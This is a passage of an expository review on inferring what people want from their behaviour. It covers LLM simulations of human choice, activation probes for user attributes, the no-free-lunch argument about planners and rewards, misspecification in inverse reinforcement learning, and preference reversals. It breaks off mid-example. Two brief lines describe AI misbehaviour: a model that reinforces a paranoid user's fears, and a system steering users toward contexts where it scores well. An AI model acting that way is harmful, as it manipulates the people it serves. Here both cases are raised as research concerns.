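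The assumption of rationality also seems to be a default that prompts and training can change. *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 reproduced people's bias towards the status quo, and that GPT-5 predicted individual decisions more precisely when the prompt asked for more human-like behaviour. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) describes a model trained to predict choices from the collection of gambles that Liu and colleagues used. After training, its written reasoning included framing, anchoring and the overweighting of large gains, and no longer described people as only maximising expected value. That reasoning may not match the computation behind the model's answers.

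Models can overrate people's abilities too. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) found that models playing a child easily answered vocabulary and reasoning questions that real students find hard. This could distort the preferences they attribute to people. If a model wrongly assumes that a customer understood the small print, it may take her signature as evidence that she wanted the terms.

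### Explaining choices in words

Someone might choose one film over another because of the genre, the cast, the mood or hundreds of other differences. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, point out that a standard preference model treats all of these as equally plausible reasons. In their example, a student picks Brown University over Penn State. She probably wants small classes and doesn't care that Brown comes first in the alphabet, but her choice fits both explanations.

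Their method uses a language model's knowledge of people to narrow down the possible reasons for a person's choices. The language model wrote reasons for picking each option in many pairs, without being told which option anyone had picked. It then condensed these reasons into ten dimensions, such as emotional depth and humour for films, or privacy and respect for tradition for moral dilemmas. The language model judged where the options fell on each dimension, and the researchers found a matching direction in the list of 4,096 numbers that represented each option. A preference model then used only those ten directions to account for a person's choices.

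The researchers tested this on 450 people choosing between actions in moral dilemmas and 449 choosing between films, with 20 choices each. About a third of each group only made choices, and for these people the researchers predicted each choice from the other 19. Predictions using the named dimensions were more accurate than predictions using ten random directions, by 8.1 percentage points on dilemmas and 6.8 points on films. The language model's ideas about what people might care about therefore helped predict what these people chose.

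Random directions are a weak baseline, though. Wojtowicz and colleagues also tested the ten directions along which the options vary most, which a standard statistical method finds without using words. The named dimensions were more accurate than these on dilemmas but only equally accurate on films, so their accuracy on films is little evidence that the names are right. Someone might keep choosing films that score high on emotional depth because she likes the actors who tend to appear in them.

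The remaining participants saw the system's guesses about their preferences after each choice and could keep or remove them. These corrections added another 4.5 points of accuracy on dilemmas. On films they made no detectable difference (−0.7 points), yet people clearly preferred the resulting summaries of their tastes to the uncorrected ones. People may sincerely endorse one description of what they want over another even when it predicts their choices no better.

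*Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026) starts with a model that predicts how interested someone is in buying a product from the reasons they gave, then replaces those reasons with ones a language model invented. The model did worse than with people's own reasons, and the invented reasons often harmed its predictions. The language model tended to repeat the selling points in the product description, even when the person had rejected them. A language model may be good at listing what people in general could care about but still be wrong about which of those things influenced a particular person.

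### Small changes of wording

To infer what someone wants, a model also has to infer what they believe. Psychologists test this kind of reasoning with short stories. Suppose a woman picks up a bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn. If she hasn't looked inside, she will expect chocolate. If the story adds that the bag is transparent, she can see the popcorn and will expect popcorn. A model that overlooks that detail might infer that she picked up the bag because she wants chocolate.

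The psychologist Tomer Ullman reported in 2023 that language models failed trivially altered versions of theory-of-mind tests. Natalie Shapira and colleagues found similar weaknesses in 2024. Passing the familiar versions was therefore poor evidence that a model was reasoning about anyone's mind.

Newer models do much better. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), GPT-5 made one partial mistake across a set of psychological tests, and models that reason before answering were generally less affected by altered wording. The paper attributes most of the improvement to greater overall capability and part of it to greater robustness.

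*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) sets a harder task, in which a model must plan actions that give other characters particular beliefs, without persuading them through conversation. GPT-5 completed about 80% of the tasks and did better than the human participants, but changes of context affected it more. Failing a question about a character's beliefs predicted failing the matching task for some models but not for GPT-5, so such questions may be a poor guide to how well a model like GPT-5 uses beliefs when planning.

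These tests mostly concern beliefs. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) examines preferences, using an agent choosing where to eat. The agent's actions suggested a liking for Japanese food only if the Japanese restaurant was closed. When it was closed, a language model reasoning step by step gave the right explanation a probability of 11.9%. Combining the model's judgements through explicit inverse planning raised this to 48.4%. When the restaurant was open, inverse planning gave that explanation a probability of 0.3%. Step-by-step reasoning may have done worse here than in the sweets experiment because the model had to consider an option the agent didn't have, whereas the sweets prompt listed every option.

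### Looking inside the network

Every result so far comes from a model's answers. Some researchers look instead at a model's activations, the numbers the network computes at each layer as it processes a text, to find out what the model stores about a person. The language model Llama 2 7B, for instance, computes 4,096 of these numbers at each layer for every word or piece of a word.

The usual tool is a linear probe. If h is the list of activations, the probe computes a weighted sum,

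score = w · h + c

and researchers adjust the weights w and the constant c until the score predicts something about the text, such as the age of the person writing. If the probe works on new texts, the activations contain that information in a form that is easy to read off.

An early study, *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and Emmons, 2023), found that a single direction in the numbers produced by an OpenAI text-embedding model was 73.7% accurate on a test of judgements about wellbeing. A language model trained on the whole dataset for that test reached 74.6%. But knowing what generally makes people better off is different from knowing what the person in the conversation wants.

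In 2024, Chen and colleagues looked for representations of the user in Llama 2 Chat 13B. They trained probes to predict a user's age, gender, education and social status from the model's activations, with accuracies of 94% to 98%. They took this as evidence that the model builds an internal representation of its user. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) predicted the same attributes without the language model, using counts of short sequences of words and letters in the same conversations. Its accuracy was almost the same as the probes', at 98% for age, 92% for gender, 97% for education and 96% for status. The users in these conversations were role-played, and their wording revealed the attributes. The probes' accuracy therefore can't establish that the model has a representation of its user, though it doesn't rule one out.

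Even when a probe finds something that isn't obvious from the wording, the network may not use it. Suppose a network stores a person's birth year in one activation, which later layers read, and a second activation happens to rise and fall with the first but has no effect on anything. A probe that reads the second will predict birth years very well. To find out whether the network uses what a probe has found, researchers intervene. They add a multiple of some direction v to the activations,

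new h = h + a × v

and let the network carry on from there. If v represents a later birth year and the network uses it, the model should now name a later year.

*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports this check on Llama 2 7B, using 8,000 prompts about named people. Earlier research had already found a direction that changes the birth year the model gives, so if a probe's direction failed to change it, the probe was at fault. The paper warns that probes fitted without a penalty on large weights tend to favour features that predict the year but don't change the model's answer when altered.

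Interventions on a model's activations also need a comparison, because a large enough change in any direction can alter the output. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) studies 13 user attributes in three small models, including Llama 3.1 8B. To make a model treat one kind of user as another, the paper adds the difference between the average activations for the two kinds, then compares the effect with that of random directions.

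The research lab Transluce reports stronger evidence that models use what they infer about users. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained decoders to read a model's beliefs about its user from its activations. The decoders worked better than asking the model directly, carried over to new contexts, and predicted how the model would behave after the researchers edited its internal workings. One motivating example is a model that infers that a user is paranoid and then reinforces his fears.

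Most of these studies look for traits, such as age or occupation, rather than wants. A travel assistant might represent its user as a middle-aged professional and predict that she will book the quiet carriage because such people often do, without representing her as wanting quiet. It would then be attributing her group's usual tastes to her. A better test would compare users who write alike and have the same age and job but want different things. If the same change to the model's activations switched its predictions from quiet carriages to cheap seats and from quiet hotels to cheap ones, that would be good evidence that the model represents a want and uses it to predict what the user will do.

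## Can behaviour alone settle what a person wants?

No amount of behaviour can settle what a person wants unless the observer also assumes something about how she turns wants into actions. The assumption might be that she chooses sensibly, that she makes certain kinds of mistake, or that her friends understand her. Her behaviour can't confirm the assumption, because an observer who makes a different one can predict every action equally well while attributing the opposite wants to her.

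### Three explanations of a smoker

Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans give the example of Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if he could have a treatment that works for everyone. He may be in denial about the risks, or he may expect to relapse whatever he does. They argue that his continued smoking doesn't show that he values it.

Armstrong and Mindermann make the problem precise. The planner p turns the reward function R into a policy π, which is a rule for what Bob does in every situation:

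p(R) = π

An observer can learn π by watching Bob, but many pairs of p and R produce the same π. Three of them fit his daily choice:

| | Reward for smoking | Reward for not smoking | Planner | What Bob does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He likes smoking and acts sensibly | 1 | 0 | Picks the higher reward | Smokes |
| He hates smoking and always acts against his wishes | −1 | 0 | Picks the lower reward | Smokes |
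| He has no preference and acts from habit | 0 | 0 | Smokes, whatever the rewards | Smokes |

An assistant that thought Bob liked smoking would keep the house stocked with cigarettes. If it thought he hated smoking, it would throw them out, and if it thought he had no preference, it would have no reason to do either.

Bob's friends would probably say instead that he wants to quit and usually acts sensibly, but that his addiction stops him from quitting. Armstrong and Mindermann call a pair like this "reasonable", meaning that it matches people's judgements about when someone is being rational. This pair also predicts that he smokes.

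You might expect that watching Bob for longer would show who is right. Suppose he walks a mile in the rain to buy cigarettes. If he likes smoking, he likes it enough to get wet. If he always acts against his wishes, he hates the rain too and has again picked the worst option. If he acts from habit, the walk is part of the habit. Asking him doesn't get round this, because his answer is one more action. When he tells his doctor that he wants to quit, he may be reporting a wish, or he may just like pleasing his doctor. Armstrong and Mindermann go further and let the observer know everything Bob would do in every possible situation, and all the explanations still fit. (A preference that never affected any of his choices would be harder still to find.)

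Bayes' rule shows why more data can't help. For any two explanations A and B,

P(A, given data) / P(B, given data) = [P(data, given A) / P(data, given B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

If A and B give every observation the same probability, the ratio in the first bracket is 1, and the odds do not change. Armstrong's essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with a theory that tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could favour relativity over the angels, but a physicist can ignore them because they make no difference to any prediction. Bob's case is different because an AI that tries to give him what he wants has to decide what to do with his cigarettes.

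### The no-free-lunch theorem

Bob's behaviour also fits wants that have nothing to do with smoking. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. Their one-line proof chooses the planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the policy. The habit explanation pairs this planner with rewards of 0, but the planner would produce the same behaviour if Bob's only wish were to swim the English Channel. Such results are called "no free lunch" because they show that no method succeeds without assumptions.

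Researchers already knew about two milder ambiguities. Behaviour doesn't determine the zero point or scale of the rewards, but this is harmless because neither affects how the person ranks her options. Different wants can also lead to the same choices in one setting, as with the traveller who avoids early trains. Watching her in enough different settings would resolve this if she always chose the best option, but not if she may be irrational in unknown ways.

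Acting on a wrong attribution can lead to a large regret, which is the best reward available minus the reward the action brings. Suppose an assistant must either supply Bob's cigarettes or throw them away, and the right choice is worth 1 to him and the wrong one −1. The wrong choice then has a regret of 2. An assistant with no idea what he wants could toss a coin, which gives an average reward of 0 and a regret of 1 whatever he wants, and it can't guarantee anything better. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that, more generally, whatever an AI does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

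This limits what can be guaranteed, but it doesn't show how likely the bad cases are. Hardly anyone believes that people systematically pursue the opposite of what they want. But if behaviour can't justify that confidence, it needs some other justification.

### Does simplicity pick out the right explanation?

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this principle doesn't rule out "Bob hates everything he does", even though that explanation sounds needlessly convoluted. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it.

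Suppose the shortest program that reproduces everything Bob does is 1,000,000 bits long. No planner and reward function can be much shorter than that in total, since running one on the other also reproduces his behaviour. But a few extra lines of code turn the program into any of these explanations:

- Bob wants to do exactly what he does at every moment, and succeeds.
- Bob wants to avoid exactly what he does at every moment, and fails.
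- Bob wants nothing, and the program is his habit.

If the extra lines take 100 bits, each of these is within about 100 bits of the shortest possible explanation. The friends' explanation probably needs more, because it has to specify which of Bob's actions are mistakes and how bad they are. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, with an apparently larger effect for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable explanation has to separate the part of each price that reflects taste from the part that reflects the irrelevant number. If such details took 50,000 bits for Bob, a standard simplicity prior, which halves the probability for each extra bit, would give his friends' explanation almost no probability.

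Even if the friends' explanation were short, we could reverse every reward in it and have the planner reverse them back before choosing. The new program would be only slightly longer and would produce the same behaviour, but it would describe Bob as wanting the opposite of everything his friends think he wants. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem either, because the habit explanation runs about as fast as the program for Bob's behaviour.

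The weakest step is the claim that the friends' explanation is more complex than its rivals. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this only as a conjecture. They point out that judgements about rationality differ between cultures, that people sometimes change these judgements in response to arguments, and that thousands of years of work have not produced a simple theory of human rationality.

The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo has challenged this step. Suppose the friends' explanation is the shortest way to generate Bob's behaviour. Then the million-bit program already contains his real wants and his real planner, and the three rivals, which are built from it, are slightly longer. A search that started with the shortest programs would find the friends' explanation first. Kokotajlo says Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the friends' explanation is complex, but not that it is more complex than the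 behaviour it explains. He adds that similar tricks produce bogus rivals to the laws of physics, and most philosophers of science wouldn't conclude that Occam's razor fails in physics.

Armstrong answered that the friends' explanation generates both Bob's behaviour and an account of his mistakes, so it should take a longer program than the behaviour alone, unless some simple rule derives the mistakes from the behaviour. Nobody has found such a rule. Kokotajlo thought this answer assumed what Armstrong needed to prove.

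Neither of them has a proof. If wants are a compact summary of behaviour, as the compression argument suggests, a short program for Bob might well contain something like them, which gives Kokotajlo some support. But the version with reversed rewards is nearly as simple. If reversing them takes 10 bits, the prior makes that version about 1,000 times less likely, but program lengths depend on the programming language, and switching languages could easily change the comparison by more than 10 bits. Kokotajlo himself suspects that simplicity isn't enough. He expects the shortest account of a person's behaviour to have many parts that don't divide neatly into a planner and a reward function, so people would still have to argue about which parts an AI should serve.

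This also limits how much Dennett's intentional stance can help here. Dennett attributes desires to predict behaviour, whereas Armstrong says in *preferences as an instinctive stance* that he attributes preferences to satisfy them. An attribution with every reward reversed works perfectly well for prediction, but would be disastrous as a guide to satisfying someone's preferences.

### Building in known biases

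Another reply is to accept that the observer needs assumptions and try to supply good ones. Evans and colleagues built models of people who have false beliefs or give in to temptation, then ran inverse planning on those models.

They represented temptation by hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward falls with the delay before it arrives:

value now = reward / (1 + k × delay)

If a person values a delayed payment at its amount divided by 1 + kD, where D is the delay in days and k = 1, then $100 today is worth 100 to him and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so he takes the $100. If both payments are 30 days further off, they are worth about 3.2 and 3.4, so he plans to wait for the $110, but when the day comes he changes his mind and takes the $100.

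In one example, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop she passes on the way. A model that assumes noisy rationality can explain this only as random error, because another branch of the doughnut shop was closer to where she started. A model that allows for temptation infers that she prefers the café, but not by enough to resist the doughnuts when they are in front of her. Beth has similar tastes but takes a longer route that avoids the shop, as though she knows she would give in.

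To test the model, Evans and colleagues asked 50 volunteers to judge one character's preference from three trips. He ended up at the doughnut shop on two of them and took a longer route to the café on the other. The model gave a 59% probability that he preferred the café, and 54% of the volunteers thought he did. A model that did not account for temptation inferred that he preferred doughnuts.

The volunteers were almost evenly split, as 54% of 50 is only 27 people. This result is better evidence that the model reproduces their uncertainty than that it identifies what someone wants. In the other experiments, volunteers' explanations also depended heavily on background information. They favoured temptation when they knew that the character was well informed and had previously gone to the café. Without that information, they more often suggested that the character had false beliefs or simply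 liked that doughnut shop. Human judgement was the only standard in these tests, and Evans and colleagues say that finding an alternative is a priority.

A bias can even make someone's wants easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a setting with a dangerous hole and two rewards. A rational person walks away from the hole whichever reward she wants more, so her path doesn't show which one she prefers. An optimist risks falling in and heads for the reward she values more. But her path helps only an observer who knows she is an optimist. One who thought she was rational might conclude that she didn't mind falling in.

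### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

Any list of biases will be incomplete, so a model that relies on one may be misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data. Steinhardt and Evans describe how misspecification can also arise when an observer misjudges what a person did, knew or was planning. For example, if someone attacks a pilot and he hits back by reflex, a video of the fight doesn't show whether the punch reflects his values.

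Their simulation of a procrastinator shows how confident a misspecified model can become. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious piece of work, such as a paper, and leaves it until the last day. After watching her put it off for six days, a model that assumes noisy rationality is very confident that she doesn't care about the work, while a model that allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident of that.

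Choosing the explanation that best predicts a person's behaviour can favour a wrong account of what they want. Suppose a student does a dull task for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. An observer who thinks she enjoys dull tasks will predict 99 of the 100 days correctly. An observer who understands her goal could predict all 100, but two small errors about her plan would reduce that to 98, below the score of the wrong explanation. The mistake becomes obvious when a shortcut to the goal appears, because the observer who thinks she enjoys the task will expect her to ignore the shortcut.

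Steinhardt and Evans accept that understanding her goal could help an observer predict finer details, such as which pages she studies, but they doubt that it always would. As an example, they note that before 2017, language models that ignored grammatical structure predicted the next word better than models that used it.

Skalse and Abate (2024) study the problem mathematically in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from behaviour. They call an assumption about the planner robust if an observer who relies on it always infers a reward function close to the true one, even though the person uses a different planner.

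Skalse and Abate have to define carefully how close two reward functions are, because functions with nearly the same numbers can express opposite preferences. For example, one might give coffee 0.01 and tea 0, while another gives coffee 0 and tea 0.01. They therefore use a distance that is 0 only when two reward functions rank all courses of action identically. If a person is noisily rational and the observer assumes so, the observer recovers her ranking exactly. But they conclude that even a very mild error in the observer's assumptions about how she chooses can lead to very large errors in the result.

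Suppose a woman slightly prefers coffee and would buy it 50.5% of the time, but a faint habit of going to the stall on the left, which sells tea, lowers the figure to 49.5%. An observer who doesn't know about the habit will infer that she prefers tea, even though the habit changed her behaviour by only one percentage point. She loses little from this mistake because she barely cares which drink she gets, but the student with the dull task could lose a lot if an assistant kept finding her more of it.

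### Learning the biases from data

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says researchers can reduce such errors either by adding detail to the planner by hand, as Evans and colleagues did, or by learning the planner from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried the second approach in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*. They simulated walkers in small mazes where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some walkers were perfectly rational, and others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation. A neural network had to learn how each kind of walker planned and what it wanted.

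In one method, the network trained on 7,000 walks with known rewards, then inferred the rewards for 1,000 more. In another, it began by imitating a perfectly rational walker, then adjusted both the planner and the rewards to fit the walks. Shah and colleagues scored each method by the share of the available reward that could be collected by acting on the rewards it inferred. Averaged over the walkers, the learning methods scored 85 to 90%, compared with 80% for assuming noisy rationality and 67% for assuming perfect rationality.

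They also measured how well each method predicted a walker's moves in new mazes, where the rewards were the same but the walls had moved. The results for the perfectly rational walker were:

| How the observer modelled the planner | Share of available reward | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Used an exact planner that matched the walker | 98% | 26% |
| Learned it from walks with known rewards | 87% | 62% |
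| Learned it, starting from rationality (two versions) | 86–89% | 63–64% |
| Learned it together with the rewards, with no starting assumption | 3% | 72% |

The method with no starting assumption best predicted what the walker would do, but its estimate of what the walker wanted was nearly worthless. The exact planner did the opposite. High accuracy is hard to achieve because a walker often has several equally good moves, so the 26% accuracy is less bad than it looks. Still, choosing a method by its predictions would have meant choosing the one that was most wrong about the rewards.

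These were simulations, and each walker had the same bias in every maze, whereas people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. Shah and colleagues also found that the benefit of learning the biases was smaller than the loss from using a neural network that planned imprecisely. Better networks could reduce that loss, but the methods that worked still relied on information that didn't come from the walker's behaviour, either advance knowledge of some of its wants or an assumption that it was close to rational.

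### Using people's interpretations of one another

In *Humans interpreting humans*, Armstrong argues that even if behaviour alone can't reveal what people want, they understand each other well because they all make nearly the same assumptions. If a man turns red, shouts at you and punches you, almost everyone would say he is angry with you, probably including the man himself. Almost everyone also agrees that drunk people are worse at carrying out long-term plans. Armstrong thinks people agree on such judgements because they use much the same mental machinery to judge each other and themselves.

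He proposes building this in as a "normative assumption" that one human's picture of another's preferences and rationality is evidence about what those really are. For Bob, this would favour his friends' explanation over the idea that he hates everything he does. The theorem still holds, because the assumption doesn't come from Bob's behaviour. But the assumption gives sensible answers in everyday cases without a complete list of human biases.

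People can agree about what someone wants and still be wrong, because if they all interpret behaviour in the same way, they can all make the same mistake. They also don't always agree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by the psychologist Joan Miller, who found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Armstrong expects shared interpretation to work well in typical situations but generalise poorly to strange ones.

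Programmers may rely on this assumption without noticing. In one of Armstrong's examples, they train a clickbait detector on articles that people are likely to click on but wouldn't really want to read. Clicking is behaviour, but the programmers judge for themselves what readers really want.

The process that produces the behaviour may also provide evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, again called Alice, who holds a very strong hand and calls her opponent Bob's bet. She may want his money and expect to win, or she may want to seduce him by letting him win and expect to lose because he looks so confident. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand. If her decisions came from a program, one could check whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. For a human Alice, one would first have to work out what the activity in her brain represents,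 which takes further assumptions.

### What human writing adds

A language model's training data contains people's interpretations of behaviour as well as records of it. Novels, advice columns and medical leaflets describe smokers who want to quit and can't, but very few texts describe a man who hates everything he does and does it anyway. A model that learns to predict such writing will probably learn to explain Bob roughly as his friends do, without anyone specifying a theory of addiction. It should also avoid some strange inferences that fit behaviour equally well. For example, one commenter on Armstrong's essay imagined an AI that infers that people want heroin, because those who try it act as though they want more, and that everyone else is making a mistake by not trying it. A language model should avoid this inference because people have written a great deal about why it is wrong.

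The model then inherits the errors in the usual interpretation. If writers tend to describe people as more rational than they are, this could help explain why the models that Liu and colleagues tested did the same. Writers also tell stock stories about particular kinds of people. If a pensioner enjoys his pipe and has no wish to stop, an assistant might still keep treating him as an addict who secretly wants help. He could say that he doesn't want to stop, but addicts in denial say the same thing, and the assistant could interpret every pipe he smokes after that as a lapse.

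## Are people's preferences stable enough to attribute?

The methods described so far are used to infer a single set of preferences from everything a person does, but a person may not have one. Her ranking of the same two options may depend on how someone asks her, change over a year, or differ between work and holiday. People's preferences seem fairly steady in narrow, familiar choices, but they are much less steady when the choice is unusual or the question is asked in an unfamiliar way.

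### Different questions, different answers

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave 173 students pairs of imaginary bets with about the same expected value. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students picked one bet from each pair, and about an hour later they named the lowest price they would accept for a ticket to play each bet.

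Someone with one underlying preference should put the higher price on the bet she chose. But 127 of the 173 students put the higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic ran two more experiments, one with buying prices instead of selling prices and one in which students played the bets for money.

| | Selling, imaginary (173 students) | Buying, imaginary (66 students) | Selling, real money (14 students) |
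|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 51% | 53% | 57% |
| Put the higher price on the safe bet | 12% | 39% | 30% |
| Chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher | 43% | 27% | 32% |
| Chose the long shot but priced the safe bet higher | 3% | 13% | 5% |

Simple random error can't easily explain these results. Suppose each student truly prefers one bet in each pair and makes occasional slips, at one fixed rate when choosing and another when pricing. The slips would move the percentages in the first two rows towards 50% but couldn't put them on opposite sides of it. But in all three experiments, most choices favoured the safe bet and most prices favoured the long shot. The students weren't indifferent either. On a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), those who chose the safe bet and then reversed had rated their preference at 3.10 on average, against 3.06 for those who stayed consistent.

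Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, but have no similar starting point when choosing between bets. The buying experiment supports this. Students chose the safe bet 73% of the time when the long shot carried the larger possible loss, and 34% of the time when it carried the smaller one, but the losses did not affect which bet they priced higher. The relative size of the winnings affected their prices but not their choices. A system that learned only from choices would therefore attribute different concerns to these students than one that learned only from prices.

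One student in the real-money experiment chose the safe bet over the long shot all three times he was asked. According to Lichtenstein and Slovic's interview transcript, he priced the safe bet at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and finally 550, with points converted to money. Taken literally, his answers are circular, because he would rather play the safe bet than the long shot, play the long shot than take 500 points, and take 500 points than play the safe bet.

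His preferences may not have been circular. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman conclude in *The causes of preference reversal* that circular preferences can't adequately explain such reversals. They attribute them mainly to the change of procedure, and especially to people overpricing long shots. If this student had been asked to choose directly between the long shot and 500 points, he might have taken the points, and the circle would have disappeared. So a modeller who finds a circle in someone's data should check whether all the comparisons came from the same kind of question.

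Preference reversals also occur with real money and among people who aren't students. Collins and James (2015) report that the reversals persisted when the economists David Grether and Charles Plott varied the method in 1979. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found them among casino patrons in Las Vegas, including for bets that lose money on average.

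Some parts of a preference may be steadier than others. In the experiment mentioned earlier, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec found that the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay. People with high digits offered more for everything, but most still offered more for the better of two wines. An assistant could rely on that ordering without knowing whether the buyer would be happy to pay $20.

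People's explanations of their choices can be unreliable too. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked volunteers which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, then used sleight of hand to give them the one they had rejected. Volunteers didn't notice most of the swaps, and many explained why they had chosen a face they had actually rejected. Little depended on these choices, so the experiment is weak evidence about preferences people care about. But it is a reason not to treat people's explanations as direct reports of why they made a choice.

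### Stability over time

To measure stability over time, researchers ask the same people the same questions twice and correlate the answers. A correlation of 1 means everyone has kept their place relative to everyone else, even if they have all become more cautious.

Researchers have studied attitudes to risk especially closely. Renato Frey, Rui Mata and colleagues found that people's own descriptions of how much risk they take were steadier than their choices in gambling tasks, and a later meta-analysis by Alexandra Bagaïni, Mata and colleagues found broadly the same. This is a problem for a system that learns only from choices, because choices were the less steady measure.

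A low correlation doesn't show that people's preferences have changed. A short gambling task is a noisy measurement, so someone whose attitude to risk hasn't changed could still answer it differently on two days. Whether the cause is noise or a real change, inconsistent answers limit how accurately any system can predict people. A high correlation between self-descriptions may partly reflect a steady self-image rather than stable preferences.

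Some changes are real, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list several causes. People learn facts, discover what they enjoy, and adapt to what is available to them. They also change their preferences on purpose, for example by practising an art form to appreciate it more. These changes don't all call for the same response. If the traveller learns that the quiet carriage is next to the engine, she may stop booking it while wanting quiet as much as ever. An assistant that had attributed to her a want for quiet would need to update only what it knows about the train, whereas one that had attributed a preference for carriage C would have to work out her preference again.

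### Stability across contexts

Suppose the traveller pays for the quiet carriage on 70% of her trips. A model with one utility function and some noise would predict 70% for every trip, and it would be well calibrated over her whole record. But she may pay for it on every work trip and on only a quarter of her holidays. If 60% of her trips are for work and the rest are holidays, her overall rate is still 70% (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.25). The model would treat this difference between contexts as noise, so its prediction would be too low for work trips and too high for holidays.

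A preference model may be a reasonable guide to the kind of task its raters judged, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it is unlikely to work well on other kinds. Raters usually answer narrow questions, such as how well a response follows an instruction. They are judging how good something is of its kind, not how good it would be for their lives as a whole.

### Do people construct their preferences or discover them?

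Slovic, Lichtenstein and many other psychologists take preference reversals as evidence that people often construct a preference when asked for it, using a method that depends on the question. Plott proposed instead that people have underlying preferences that they discover through experience. On his view, people respond impulsively to an unfamiliar choice at first, and their choices become consistent once they have had practice, real incentives and feedback.

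The real-money experiment supports the view that people construct their preferences when asked. The students had practice trials, and before each final answer the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and invited them to reconsider. They still chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher 32% of the time.

Evidence for discovery comes from experiments that gave people more experience. In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Grether and Cox (1996) tested the effects of incentives, repetition and feedback, both in markets and outside them. Collins and James credit these conditions with reducing reversals. In some other experiments with repetition and feedback, the reversals that remained went about equally in both directions, as random errors would.

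This shows that people can become consistent, but not that they have discovered preferences they already had. An auction that makes people pay for overpricing long shots will bring their prices down whether or not they had a settled preference beforehand. A better test would give people different kinds of experience and check whether each person still ended up with the same preferences. If the preferences depended on the kind of experience, it would be more accurate to say that people had constructed them.

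For an AI system, it matters how much practice a person has had with a choice. Preferences are probably steadiest for familiar, repeated choices, and which of two things someone prefers is probably steadier than the price she puts on either. Someone who buys coffee every day has made that choice hundreds of times and lived with the results, but she may be stranded by a storm only once in her life. If that happens, she may have no settled preference between a hotel and a bus until an AI assistant asks, and the wording of its question could affect her answer.

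### Attributing something looser than a utility function

Sometimes a person neither prefers one of two options nor regards them as equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must either stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty or move to one that offers material security but no political freedom. If she valued the options equally, an extra $100 on one side would decide her choice, and if it doesn't, she has what they call a preferential gap. The economist Michael Mandler, in *Economics without Preferences*, describes the view that people who find their options incomparable in this way need not be irrational. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete. A utility function can't represent a gap because it has to give one option a higher number or make them equal.

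A modeller has at least three alternatives to a single utility function:

- **A distribution over utility functions.** The observer at the coffee stall put 0.94 on one hypothesis because he didn't know what the woman liked, and more observations would bring that figure closer to 1 or 0. If her liking for coffee really varies from day to day, some spread will remain however long he watches. A model should keep these two kinds of uncertainty apart.
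- **A function that takes the context as an input.** This handles the traveller's work trips and holidays, provided the system can tell which kind of trip she is on.
- **A set of partial preferences.** The model ranks some options and leaves others unranked. For example, it might give one job a value between 6 and 9 and another a value between 5 and 8, and attribute no preference because the ranges overlap.

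All of these alternatives need more data than a single function, and they leave more questions unanswered. A list of every comparison a person would make could represent her preferences exactly, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that it would take up enormous space and give little guidance about a choice that wasn't on it.

A context-dependent function also gives a system that maximises its total score across contexts an incentive to steer the user into contexts where it is easier to score well. For instance, it might persuade her to ask for things that are easy to provide.

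### What happens if a system assumes consistency?

A woman picks tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa, and cocoa over tea whenever she is offered only two of them. When she is offered all three, she picks tea a sixth of the time, coffee a third of the time, and cocoa half the time. No utility function can produce her choices between pairs.

Suppose her assistant uses cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework in which a machine tries to satisfy a person's utility function without knowing what it is. In the usual version, the machine assumes that the person acts optimally given her true utility function. This assistant considers two utility functions equally likely:

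| | Tea | Coffee | Cocoa |
|---|---|---|---|
| She likes coffee best | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| She likes cocoa best | 0 | 5 | 10 |

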